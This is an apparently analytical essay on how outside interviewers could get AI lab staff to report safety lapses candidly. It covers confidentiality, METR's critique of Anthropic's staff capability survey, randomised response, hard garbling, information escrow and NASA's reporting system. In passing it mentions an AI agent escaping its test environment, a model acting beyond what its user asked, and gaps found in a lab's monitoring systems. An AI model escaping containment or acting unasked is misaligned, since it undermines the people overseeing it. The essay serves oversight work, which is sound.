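No manager or company lawyer should attend the interviews. The presence of other people affects how much interviewees distort their answers to sensitive questions, and a representative of the employer is among the worst people to have in the room. A lab can protect its trade secrets by agreeing beforehand which technical details are off limits, without having its lawyer hear what employees think of their managers. Employees should be free to bring their own lawyers.

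A recording preserves the exact words, which helps interviewers compare rounds, but the voice on it could identify an employee who may have just accused their boss. For most interviews, it is probably better to have one interviewer ask questions and another take notes, and to read back the important passages so that the employee can correct them. Interviewees should not make their own recording either. A manager who knows that one exists can ask to hear it, and an employee who expects that request will say only what they would say in front of the manager.

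### What a promise of confidentiality achieves

The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) concludes that misreporting on sensitive questions is quite common and depends largely on the survey's design and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. Between 30% and 70% of people who test positive for drugs in clinical tests underreport their drug use in surveys. Surveys can also put smoking rates as much as nine percentage points below the rates that biological tests indicate.

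If lab staff behaved like those drug users, the candour rate would be between 0.3 and 0.7, with the one half used in the earlier sampling examples in the middle. The comparison is loose because drug users are reporting their own conduct, and an engineer may find it easier to describe something a colleague did, or harder if a career depends on it. But the figures show why a survey can be mostly accurate and still miss much of the problem. If 10 of 100 engineers have bypassed an approval rule and half of them deny it, 95 of the 100 answers are true, but the interviewers have heard about only half of the cases.

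In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Eleanor Singer and colleagues combined the experiments on promises of confidentiality. They found no support for the general idea that stronger promises improve response, but when the questions were sensitive, stronger promises had a small, statistically significant benefit. An interview programme should therefore promise confidentiality, since its questions are sensitive, but should not expect the promise alone to make reluctant people speak frankly.

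In one of Singer's own experiments, few people refused to answer any particular question. The questions that more than 3% skipped were all about behaviour rather than attitudes. People promised absolute confidentiality skipped fewer of these than the other groups did, and some of the differences were statistically significant. But people who answer may still answer falsely, and the promise had no large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers.

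Interviewers at an AI lab cannot honestly promise absolute confidentiality. They would have to warn informants, as bank examiners do, that a court or a colleague may discover who they are. But they can state exactly what they do promise. An engineer can assess a promise like "We will not tell Anthropic that you spoke to us, and two people will see these notes", unlike a general assurance of confidentiality.

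Singer also found hints that asking for a signature before the interview makes people more guarded, and that asking for it afterwards produces better data. Interviewers could explain the terms and get spoken consent at the start, then ask for any signature at the end. They might also consider whether they need a signature, because a signed form proves that the person took part.

### Typing an answer instead of saying it

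People tend to admit more on a questionnaire they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. When experimenters compared the two methods, respondents reported more sexual partners and more sexually transmitted diseases on the questionnaire. The method made no difference to how many reported ever having used drugs, so the advantage does not extend to every sensitive subject.

Interviewers can combine spoken and typed answers in one meeting. The interviewer hands over a tablet and looks elsewhere while the employee types answers to the five or six most sensitive questions. This way, the employee does not have to admit something to a stranger face to face. If the programme can link the tablet to the employee, the answers are confidential but not anonymous, and the interviewer must say so. Afterwards, without having seen the answers, the interviewer can ask whether the employee wants to talk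 about any of the questions.

A tablet may reassure lab staff less than it reassures the public, because security engineers know better than most people what a device can log. Some evidence suggests that the benefit of computer questionnaires has shrunk over the years, perhaps because people have learned to distrust what happens to the data. A paper form and an envelope would worry staff less, although handwriting can also identify people. Randomised response, which uses chance to hide what any single answer means, offers stronger protection.

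### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

People willing to answer honestly can still mislead an interviewer if the question is poor. *Self-reports*, a review of research on how questions shape answers, finds that wording, format and context strongly influence what people say about their attitudes and behaviour. All three caused problems in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

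According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic surveyed its staff because the model had passed most of the automated tests that could once have shown it to be incapable. The company asked 16 technical staff whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of AI, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance.

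Eleven people answered that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely with the improvements, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely" because several of them had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. For example, some also thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card's summary therefore gives the result as 0 of 16, although the original answers appear on the next page.

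METR saw the survey questions when it reviewed the risk report, and it objected to several features of the survey. On METR's scale, a "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | Rating | METR's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as under 50% | The risk could be anywhere from 0% to 50% | Significant | Add an option such as "under 1%", or accept any percentage |
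| The survey was a main input to the conclusion | Staff judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Significant | Report other evidence, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency |
| The summary counted a missing answer as a "no" | The summary was inaccurate | Significant | Say that one person never answered directly |
| The title, opening and labels mentioned the purpose or the expected result | They might steer people towards low estimates | Minor | Use neutral wording |
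| Anthropic followed up only with the five | People may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey | Minor | None specific to follow-up |
| There were 16 respondents | The sample was small | Minor | Survey more people, and describe their access to the model |

The format was the survey's most serious flaw. Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have produced the same result as sixteen who each saw a 1% chance. A board would want to respond very differently to those two opinions. Anthropic used the survey to support a claim that the risk was very low, so it needed to distinguish "improbable" from "slightly less likely than not".

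The survey's context could also bias answers, though more subtly. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards. Respondents read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs in deciding whether that level applied. METR did not think it inappropriate to mention this purpose. But an employee who reads it knows that a high answer may create work, delay and stricter rules for colleagues. The label on the table with the crucial question described capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so respondents learned what their employer expected before they answered.

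METR's low rating for the sample size seems right, because a survey of 16 people could easily miss a minority view. If one in ten technical staff thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. But Anthropic expected that if a model had crossed the threshold, many staff across most of the company would answer "yes", and 16 people are enough to detect that.

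The follow-up deserves more attention than its rating suggests. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure on the five, but following up with only one side biases a result even without pressure. Suppose 100 people answer, and 40 of them really think replacement is likely. If one in ten on each side misreads the question, six people who think it unlikely answer "likely" and four who think it likely answer "unlikely", so the first count is 42. If the company then clears up misunderstandings only among those 42, it removes the six mistakes but leaves the other four. The count falls to 36, which is further from the true figure of 40 than 42 was.

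At Anthropic, some of the five had apparently answered a different question from the one the company meant to ask. This suggests the question was unclear, in which case some of the other eleven may have misread it too. Anthropic told METR that the person who never answered directly "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but the person still did not answer "no". METR listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

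METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic. So the survey did not lead to a wrong conclusion, but a lab will not always have months of public use to rely on. Anthropic called the case for Opus 4.6 more tenuous than for any previous model.

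### What changed in later surveys

Anthropic next surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, probably too early to take much account of METR's recommendations. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic wrote that it had not held a clarifying dialogue with staff, but suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had the last time. Reporting the answers as staff gave them was an improvement, though the company still expected clarification to move them only downward.

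The same habit affected a less formal inquiry. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. The company acknowledged that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. It could have removed this bias by also picking a few projects where staff said AI had contributed little and investigating them just as thoroughly.

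Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances that had made Mythos Preview unusually capable, to confirm that they had not had significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. It gave external reviewers additional detail about the advances. An outsider would also want to know what the interviewers asked, because the same researcher could give different answers to "You did this without much help from the model, didn't you?" and "Which parts of this did the model do?"

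By then Anthropic no longer based its main conclusion on the survey. The most significant factor was that it had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement by talking with employees and observing their work. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it again named daily use as the most significant finding, alongside measurements of how fast its models were improving.

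METR's advice on wording was therefore less applicable, but staff opinion was no less important. The officer was still learning from employees, now through conversations whose questions no outsider could inspect. METR could find the faults in the survey of 16 because it could read the questions. For the same reason, an interview programme should publish its questions, or at least show them to a reviewer.

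### Two questions rewritten

The replacement question can be rewritten so that it makes the comparison concrete and accepts any probability:

> Think of the work that an entry-level researcher in your area did last month. Suppose your team had three months to build tools around this model. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model could then do all of that work to the same standard, with no more supervision than the researcher needs?

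The interviewer then asks for the probability that the model could do the same work today, with existing tools. Anyone who gives a higher figure for today than for three months from now has probably misunderstood something, and the interviewer can find out what. This check can catch estimates that are too high or too low. The interviewer should also ask how long the person has used the model, and report the answers of heavy and light users separately. Anthropic noted that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it.

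The second question to rewrite is the one about capabilities that the company did not expect to see. It invited people to list the model's weaknesses, and someone who thought that it had none would have had little to write. A neutral version describes a task and leaves the expectation to the respondent:

> A researcher gets a task that should take a week, with the usual number of details left unclear. What is the probability that, three months from now, the model could complete a task like this without help, as reliably as an entry-level researcher?

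The interviewer would repeat this for about ten tasks, including some that the model can probably already do, so that the list does not suggest an answer. Several of the tasks would be ones that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reportedly do poorly, such as weighing the organisation's priorities or revising a plan after new information arrives.

A precise probability can still be inaccurate, and METR doubts that staff are well calibrated on such questions, especially when they have to guess what better tools could get out of a model they have barely used. But interviewers can later score a specific probability with the usual measure, the Brier score, which they cannot do with an answer of "under 50%". The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the model still cannot do the task after three months,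 a forecast of 40% scores 0.16 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004. If it can, they score 0.36 and about 0.96. A single task shows very little about who forecasts well, but ten tasks in each of four rounds would show a good deal.

Questions about productivity need the same care. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true gain from Mythos Preview is a bit lower than the fourfold increase its staff estimated in March 2026. Such gains are hard to estimate partly because "productivity uplift" can mean several things. Redwood Research suggests a precise definition, in which a fourfold gain means the company would be equally happy to give up AI if each technical employee could instead work four hours for every hour they work now. Respondents may find that comparison strange, but they would all be estimating the same thing.

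### An interview guide

Interviewers should not spend the meeting on facts that the lab can supply in writing. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks and written answers to a questionnaire, and METR also interviewed a member of the company's AI R&D Intel team. If interviewers already have the written material, they could divide an hour as follows.

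| Part | Minutes | What the interviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 5 | Do you understand what we promise, and how the promise could fail? |
| Open question | 10 | What has changed in your work since the last round that an outsider should know about? |
| Fixed core | 25 | The four questions below, in the same words and order every time |
| Forecasts and sensitive questions | 10 | The employee types or writes the answers |
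| Close | 10 | What should we have asked? Who else, or which record, could tell us more? |

The open question comes early because a list of specific topics would suggest what the interviewer wants to hear. An engineer who has just answered four questions about testing and approvals is likely to mention another problem with testing, and may forget the odd thing that a model did in April. The fixed core follows:

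1. When did your team last shorten, postpone or skip a test, and what happened?
2. When did somebody last object to a decision on safety grounds, and what became of the objection?
3. When did an approval or access rule last get in the way of your work, and what did people do?
4. When did a model last do something that its user had not asked for, and who looked into it?

Each question is about the last time something happened because people can describe an event better than they can estimate a rate. An engineer asked "How often do people bypass the rule?" has to search their memory, decide what counts and do some arithmetic, whereas "When did this last happen?" requires only one memory and gives the interviewer a date to check. The answers also allow a rough estimate of the rate. If events occur at random at a steady rate, the average time since the last one equals the average time between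 them. For example, if the last bypass engineers saw was on average 20 days ago, each sees one about every 20 days. The estimate has to allow for people who have never seen one, and for the tendency to remember dramatic events as more recent than they were.

The question "When did this last happen?" presumes that it has happened. This makes it easier to admit, but it might also push an obliging interviewee to offer a trivial example. Interviewers can reduce this problem by saying at the start that "never, as far as I know" is an acceptable answer to any question.

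A reassuring answer needs as much follow-up as an alarming one. For every reply, the interviewer asks whether the employee saw the event or heard about it, and what record would confirm it. If the reply is "never", the interviewer asks, "If somebody had skipped a test, how would you have found out?" An engineer who says that the test results go to the whole team has given real evidence that nobody skipped one, while an engineer who says "I suppose I wouldn't" has not. A survey would count both as a "no". Interviewers should spend about the same time on both reassuring and alarming answers, so that nobody learns to say "no" to get back to work sooner.

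The core questions are only useful for comparison if they stay the same. METR used identical wording when it asked technical workers about the value of AI in 2025, 2026 and 2027, so differences between the years cannot come from the wording. When interviewers discover that a core question is bad, they can ask a random half of the interviewees the old version and the other half the new one for one round. If 20% report a skipped test under the old wording and 35% under the new, and the groups are large enough, the interviewers know roughly how much of any later increase to attribute to the new wording.

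Bad questions are easier to fix if they are found before the first round. The interviewers could try the guide on ten former employees, asking each to explain every question in their own words before answering it. A trial like this would probably have shown Anthropic that people were picturing different thresholds, while it could still fix the question.

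## Survey methods that give respondents deniability

Survey researchers have designed several methods for cases where a well-worded question is not enough, such as when an engineer thinks a truthful "yes" could end their career. Most of these methods add randomness to the answers, which gives respondents deniability but still lets researchers estimate how many people engaged in the behavior in question.

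### Randomised response with a die

Stanley Warner proposed the oldest of these methods, randomised response, in 1965. At an AI lab, a version with a die would work as follows:

1. The interviewer asks, "Have you bypassed the approval rule for AI agents in the past three months?"
2. The engineer rolls a die that nobody else can see.
3. On a one, the engineer says "yes" whatever the truth is. On a six, the engineer says "no". On any other number, the engineer answers truthfully.
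4. The interviewer writes down the answer without knowing what the die showed.

The interviewer cannot tell a forced "yes" from a true one, but knows how many forced ones to expect. If *p* is the share of engineers who have bypassed the rule and λ is the share who say "yes", then

λ = 1/6 + (2/3)*p*

because one roll in six forces a "yes" and four in six call for the truth. Solving for *p* gives

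*p* = (λ − 1/6) / (2/3)

Suppose 50 of 150 engineers say "yes". About 25 of them will have rolled a one, which leaves 25 true admissions from the 100 or so people who had to answer truthfully. The estimate is therefore 25%, which matches the formula.

Deniability makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/*n*) / (2/3), or 5.8 percentage points here, compared with 3.5 points if the same 150 people had truthfully answered a direct question. The die method needs about 2.7 times as many respondents to be equally precise. With 16 respondents, the number in Anthropic's staff survey of early 2026, the standard error is about 18 points, and an estimate of 25% would be compatible with anything from zero to 60%. The method is therefore too imprecise to use with small teams.

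The protection is also only partial. In the example, there is a 62.5% chance that a person who says "yes" has bypassed the rule, compared with 25% before anyone answered. A manager who saw the answers could not prove anything, but might stop giving that person good projects anyway. Forcing more of the answers would protect people better but require a still larger sample.

### Lists and birthdays

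List experiments, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* also calls the item count technique, give respondents deniability without a die. Half the respondents see, say, four harmless statements, such as "I worked on a Sunday last month", and report how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same four plus "I bypassed the approval rule". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.1, an estimated 20% bypassed the rule. The estimate is imprecise because most of the variation in the answers comes from the harmless statements. With 150 people split into two groups and a standard deviation of 1 in individual counts, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, nearly three times that of the die method. Anyone who answers "five" also reveals that they bypassed the rule.

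The crosswise model pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one whose answer has a known probability, such as whether the respondent's mother was born between January and March. The respondent says only whether the two answers are the same or different. The method is attractive because nobody has to give a forced answer, and it usually produces higher estimates than direct questions do. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared the two methods on 141 items from 33 publications and found that the crosswise estimates were 4.88 percentage points higher on average.

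Researchers have often taken such a difference as a sign of greater honesty, but careless answers can produce it too. Suppose nobody at a lab has bypassed the rule, and 10% of respondents tick "same" or "different" at random because they are bored or confused. The crosswise formula would then estimate that 5% had bypassed it. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, concluded that false positives of this kind undermine the crosswise model. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, raise the same concern about other special questioning techniques. A lab accused on the basis of a crosswise survey could fairly ask how much of the estimate came from careless answers.

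### Why respondents break the rules

In nine experiments, *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that randomised response could also give lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. Respondents worried that others would read an innocent answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable, or when the question merely presented it as desirable, which supports this explanation. A simple change designed to ease this worry reduced the problem.

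In the die example, suppose the 25% who bypassed the rule follow the instructions, but every innocent engineer who rolls a one refuses to say "yes". The number of yeses falls from 50 to about 31, and the estimate falls from 25% to about 6%. Everyone who still says "yes" has bypassed the rule, so the answer no longer offers any deniability. Once engineers realise this, the guilty ones will stop saying "yes" as well.

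Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that such unravelling makes randomised response unsuitable for systematic use in organisations. In theory, if informants fear retaliation, randomised response is no better than asking directly. In their laboratory experiments it worked much better than the theory predicted, but behaviour moved towards the prediction when players could learn from other people's experience. Colleagues at a lab can easily compare experiences, so randomised response might work in the first round of an interview programme and stop working in later rounds.

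### Garbled reporting

Alternatively, the people running the programme can add the noise, so that respondents cannot remove it. The idea comes from *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018), which considers a manager who can credibly threaten to punish an employee if anyone intervenes. If auditors come only after a report, the manager can infer from their arrival that the employee talked. The manager also gives up very little by making the threat, because if it works, nobody reports, no auditors come, and the manager never has to carry it out. An authority that responds too readily to reports therefore stops people from making them.

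Suppose a lab has 100 teams and somebody in five of them reports a problem. If auditors examine those five teams and a random fifth of the other 95, they visit 24 teams, and only about 21% of those contain a person who reported. A manager who punishes staff after every visit will mostly punish people who kept quiet, which makes retaliation more damaging to the manager. Employees also have less reason to stay silent, since silence no longer guarantees that the auditors will stay away. The drawback is that auditors must examine 24 teams instead of five.

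Hard garbling applies the same idea to survey answers. The survey system records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a fixed share π of the "no" answers to "yes". The estimate is then

*p* = (λ − π) / (1 − π)

where λ is now the recorded share. With π at 20% and a true rate of 25%, the system records a "yes" for 60 of 150 people, and a recorded "yes" is genuine with a probability of 62.5%, exactly as with the die. Here, however, even if every respondent says "no", a fifth of the records still show "yes", so the deniability does not unravel.

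The survey system can also fix the number of forced answers in advance. If it picks exactly 30 of the 150 people and records "yes" for them whatever they say, the standard error falls to 4.0 points, because researchers know how many answers were forced.

| Method | Standard error with 150 respondents and a true rate of 25% | Sample needed for the precision of a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered truthfully | 3.5 points | 1 times |
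| Garbling with a fixed number of forced answers | 4.0 points | 1.25 times |
| Die | 5.8 points | 2.7 times |
| List experiment | About 16 points | About 21 times |

Fixing the number of forced answers gives respondents slightly less protection if the data leak. If a manager knows that the system forced exactly one answer in a team of five, and sees that all five recorded answers are "yes", the manager can infer that at least four of them are genuine.

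### The experiment with garment workers

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. Interviewers from a university institute telephoned 2,245 workers at two plants, outside working hours, and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to either direct questions or garbling, which set a fifth of answers to "yes". They also varied whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies, and whether the interviewer asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

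Interviewers told the garbling group that the system would record at least one in five answers as "yes", so anyone who reported a problem would not be the only one. They then checked that the workers understood. The explanation made the survey only about 4% longer on average.

| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group (direct questions, no chat, team recorded) | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
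| Increase due to garbling | 4.5 points | 4.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Everyone asked directly | 8.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Everyone asked with garbling | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.7% |

Relative to the control group, reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. These percentages are imprecise because only about six people in the control group reported physical harassment and about seven reported sexual harassment. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, but they are also uncertain. A later presentation of the results, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024), uses wider standard errors, which imply a range of just under 1 to about 8 percentage points for the increase in reports of physical harassment.

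If the garbled figures were accurate, the candour rate for direct questions would have been about one third for physical and sexual harassment and nearly two thirds for threats. The true candour rates are probably lower, since some victims will have said "no" even with garbling. The factory's own reporting channels would have picked up even less, between about a sixth and a quarter of what workers reported with garbling.

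The simpler measures achieved less. Friendly conversation had no clear effect on reporting overall. It may have made women more willing to report and men less willing, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the respondent's team and supervisor possibly increased reports of physical harassment, but not of the other two types of harassment. An interviewer at a lab should therefore not assume that being friendly and removing a few identifying details will get frightened staff to talk.

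### Whether the extra reports were true

Like researchers who use the crosswise model, Boudreau and colleagues count additional admissions, so they also have to show that these are true. About 9% of the garbling group got at least one comprehension question wrong. Garbling still increased reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points when the researchers counted all of those people's answers as "no". They also checked whether some workers might be making false accusations to get a supervisor's job. If so, garbling should have had more effect on better-educated workers, since mostly they would have enough schooling to be promoted, but it did not consistently do so.

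Workers may have responded to the reassuring script, which told them that the system made it safe to report, rather than to the garbling itself. After the harassment questions, interviewers asked everyone directly whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The garbling group reported this no more often than the others, so the script probably had not made them more trusting in general. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive.

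*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a larger experiment with 5,377 workers in three to five factories. Interviewers would question workers either directly or with garbling at 1% or 20%, and would give all groups assurances that were as similar as possible. If 1% works as well as 20%, workers may value even slight deniability, or they may not have understood the numbers. To test whether garbling leads people to report things that did not happen, interviewers would also ask about fatal accidents, which the researchers can check against newspaper reports. The researchers report in the plan that they had already replicated the main effect in a community survey and a pilot. The registry entry (Boudreau, 2026), last updated in January 2026, contains no results.

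Lab staff would find the arithmetic easier than the garment workers did, who had under seven years of schooling on average. They would also be quicker to ask who knows which answers the system forced. In the garment survey, the interviewer heard the worker's real answer, so garbling protected workers from their employer but not from the interviewer. A lab survey could avoid this by having staff type their answers into software that garbles them before storing anything. Staff should be able to inspect the code, and the software should delete the list of forced answers, since the estimate requires only the number of forced answers.

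Another difference is that the garment workers were reporting what someone had done to them. An engineer who admits to bypassing a rule risks punishment for the act as well as for the report. Deniability matters more to that engineer, but nobody has tested whether it is enough to get an honest answer.

### Information escrow

Sometimes people keep quiet because they do not want to be the only one to speak. Information escrow, which Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described in a 2012 law review article, addresses this by having a trusted third party keep an employee's report sealed until a second report matches it. The third party then releases both, so the employee risks nothing with the employer unless a colleague has made the same complaint.

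Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrow would help much at the garment factories. They found that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. Among teams where a worker reported threats, 17% had a second. If the company waited for a second report before acting, it would miss most cases.

This probably overstates the problem, because the researchers calculated these shares from about seven respondents per team, while the average team had 53 workers. If 7.7% of the whole team had experienced sexual harassment, an average team would have about four victims, and an escrow open to everyone could match more of them. The figures do show that a rule requiring two reports works badly when only a small share of a team participates.

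At an AI lab, the usefulness of escrow would depend on how many people know about a problem. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 20% chance of making an ordinary report. If ten people know, there is an 89% chance of at least one report. Escrow needs two reports, so it would have to raise each person's chance of reporting to about 33% to match that. If only three people know, the chance of at least one ordinary report is 49%, and escrow would have to raise each person's chance of reporting to about 49% to match it. Escrow is therefore best for conduct that many people have seen, such as a senior manager repeatedly overruling testers.

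Waiting for a second report can also make reports less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a potential abuser and several potential victims. When the punishment is large relative to what the abuser gains, each victim's decision to report depends on whether others are likely to report. Reports can then become almost uninformative, and the probability of abuse is high. One of their remedies is a smaller punishment. This suggests that a match between reports about a lab should lead to a modest response, such as an inspection of records, rather than directly to a public accusation.

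Matching is also harder for safety problems than for harassment, where two people can name the same person. One engineer might deposit a note about a cancelled test, and another might deposit one about a misleading sentence in a system card, without either knowing that the sentence describes the test. For such notes to be matched, depositors would have to fill in fixed fields, such as the model, the month and the rule concerned. The escrow holder would then have a database of named accusations, and a leak of it would be worse than a leak of garbled answers.

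### What to use at a lab

| What the interviewers want to know | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What share of staff bypasses a safety rule? | Garbled questionnaire for the whole staff | The answer is incriminating, and a yes or no is enough |
| The same, in a single survey by an organisation that staff do not yet trust | Die | Respondents control the noise themselves |
| Has a particular manager repeatedly suppressed objections? | Escrow, if many people have seen it | Colleagues can name the same person |
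| Did one small team hide a failed test? | Interviews and records | The sample is too small for an estimate |
| Which test, which model and which night? | Interviews and records | Yes-or-no answers contain no details |

A garbled questionnaire takes a few minutes, so a programme can send it to everyone. If 600 people at a lab of 1,000 respond, the software forces a fifth of the answers, and 10% have truly bypassed a rule, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, small enough to detect a doubling of the rate between rounds. A list experiment with the same 600 people would have a standard error of about 8 points and could easily miss that change.

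Repeating the survey weakens deniability, because a person's recorded answers can be combined to infer the true one. With the die or with 20% garbling, a person whose true answer is "yes" is five times as likely to have a "yes" on record as a person whose true answer is "no". If a quarter of staff have bypassed a rule, a person with one recorded "yes" has a 62.5% chance of having done so. The chance rises to about 89% after two successive "yes" answers and to more than 99% after four, assuming that the true answer stays the same and the system draws new forced answers each round. The programme should therefore keep only the totals from each round and delete the individual answers. It can still interview the same people repeatedly about other things, as long as it does not link their garbled answers across rounds.

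The main limitation of these surveys is that they estimate how common a problem is without providing details to investigate. An interviewer cannot ask a person with a recorded "yes" what happened, because the software generated some of those answers, and following up would reveal which ones were real. For this reason, Boudreau and colleagues could ask whether harassed workers had used the factory's internal channels only among workers they had asked about harassment directly. Escrow preserves the details, but nobody can read them until a match arrives, which may happen too late or never.

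Weak evidence also justifies only mild responses. Boudreau and colleagues think a garbled report could reasonably lead to training or a more thorough annual review for a manager, but not to dismissal. At a lab, interviewers who find a high rate of bypassed approvals in one department could hold more conversations there and request a month of access logs.

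## What happens to an answer

An interview can supply the details that a garbled survey leaves out, but those details may identify the person who gave them. Suppose an engineer says the automated monitor for her team's AI agents was off for a week in June, although the lab stated in its latest risk report that the monitor covered all internal use. If she is right, regulators are relying on a false statement. But so far the interviewers have only her word, and she could lose her job if the lab learns she spoke.

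### From a statement to a finding

The interviewers write up the conversation the same day, while they still remember what the employee saw herself and what she heard from others. They replace her name with a code and store the list matching codes to names separately, where only one or two people can open it. They need the list to ask her follow-up questions and to interview her again in later rounds. The notes should also leave out details such as "joined the team in May", which can identify her as easily as a name.

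Next, the interviewers look for corroboration. They can ask other people when a monitor last failed, without mentioning June. If a colleague names the same week, the interviewers have to find out how the colleague knows, because two people who heard it from the same third person count as one source. Records are better evidence of dates, and the monitor's log should have a gap in June. But a complete log does not prove that the monitoring worked. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities.

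Corroboration matters because honest people make mistakes. If 2% of employees misremember something harmless as a violation, a round of 60 interviews has about a 70% chance of producing at least one false report at a lab where nothing is wrong. Two people are much less likely to make the same mistake independently. A scale can specify an action for each level of evidence.

| Evidence | What the interviewers can do |
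|---|---|
| Somebody heard about it | Ask about it in other interviews |
| One person saw it | Request records |
| Two people saw it independently | Report it to the lab as probable |
| Records confirm it | Report it as a fact |

The scale measures how strong the evidence is, and the interviewers should rate the danger separately. One person's account of a theft in progress deserves a faster response than full documentation that a form was filed late.

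The lab should see the draft finding before anyone else, since there may be an innocent explanation, such as a backup monitor that ran that week. It should not see the notes or individual answers, because it could then go back only to the people who gave worrying answers, as Anthropic did in early 2026. If the lab's explanation does not account for the finding, the interviewers send the finding to the board or a regulator with the lab's reply. The public version can be less specific: "One automated safeguard did not run for seven days in the second quarter, and the risk report did not mention this."

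### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has used a similar process for 50 years. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned only its own pilots. AI labs could easily repeat this pattern if one discovers how an agent escaped its test environment and tells only its own staff.

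The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which does not punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how its staff, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, process a report:

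1. Two analysts read it within five working days.
2. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that could fix the problem.
3. They combine it with any other reports of the same event.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
5. They remove everything that could identify the reporter, and send back the strip of the form that carries the name, as a receipt.
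6. They check the finished record, add it to a public database and destroy the original.

NASA therefore keeps a name only while it may still need to ask questions, so it has no name to leak afterwards. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. An interview programme cannot copy this completely, because it needs the names of people it plans to interview again, but it can delete everyone else's at the end of each round.

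ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023 and more than 2.3 million in its first 50 years. NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, at a processing cost of about $3 million, or $24 each, according to its 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*. Airlines forward about 85% of the reports from their own reporting systems. Most reporters have therefore already told their employer, and ASRS mainly gives them protection from the regulator, whereas an engineer at an AI lab needs protection from the employer.

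Few reports to NASA lead to immediate action. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. Interviewers at a lab should also expect most answers to be useful only as background.

Reporters get limited immunity in return. The FAA promises not to use their reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

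- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

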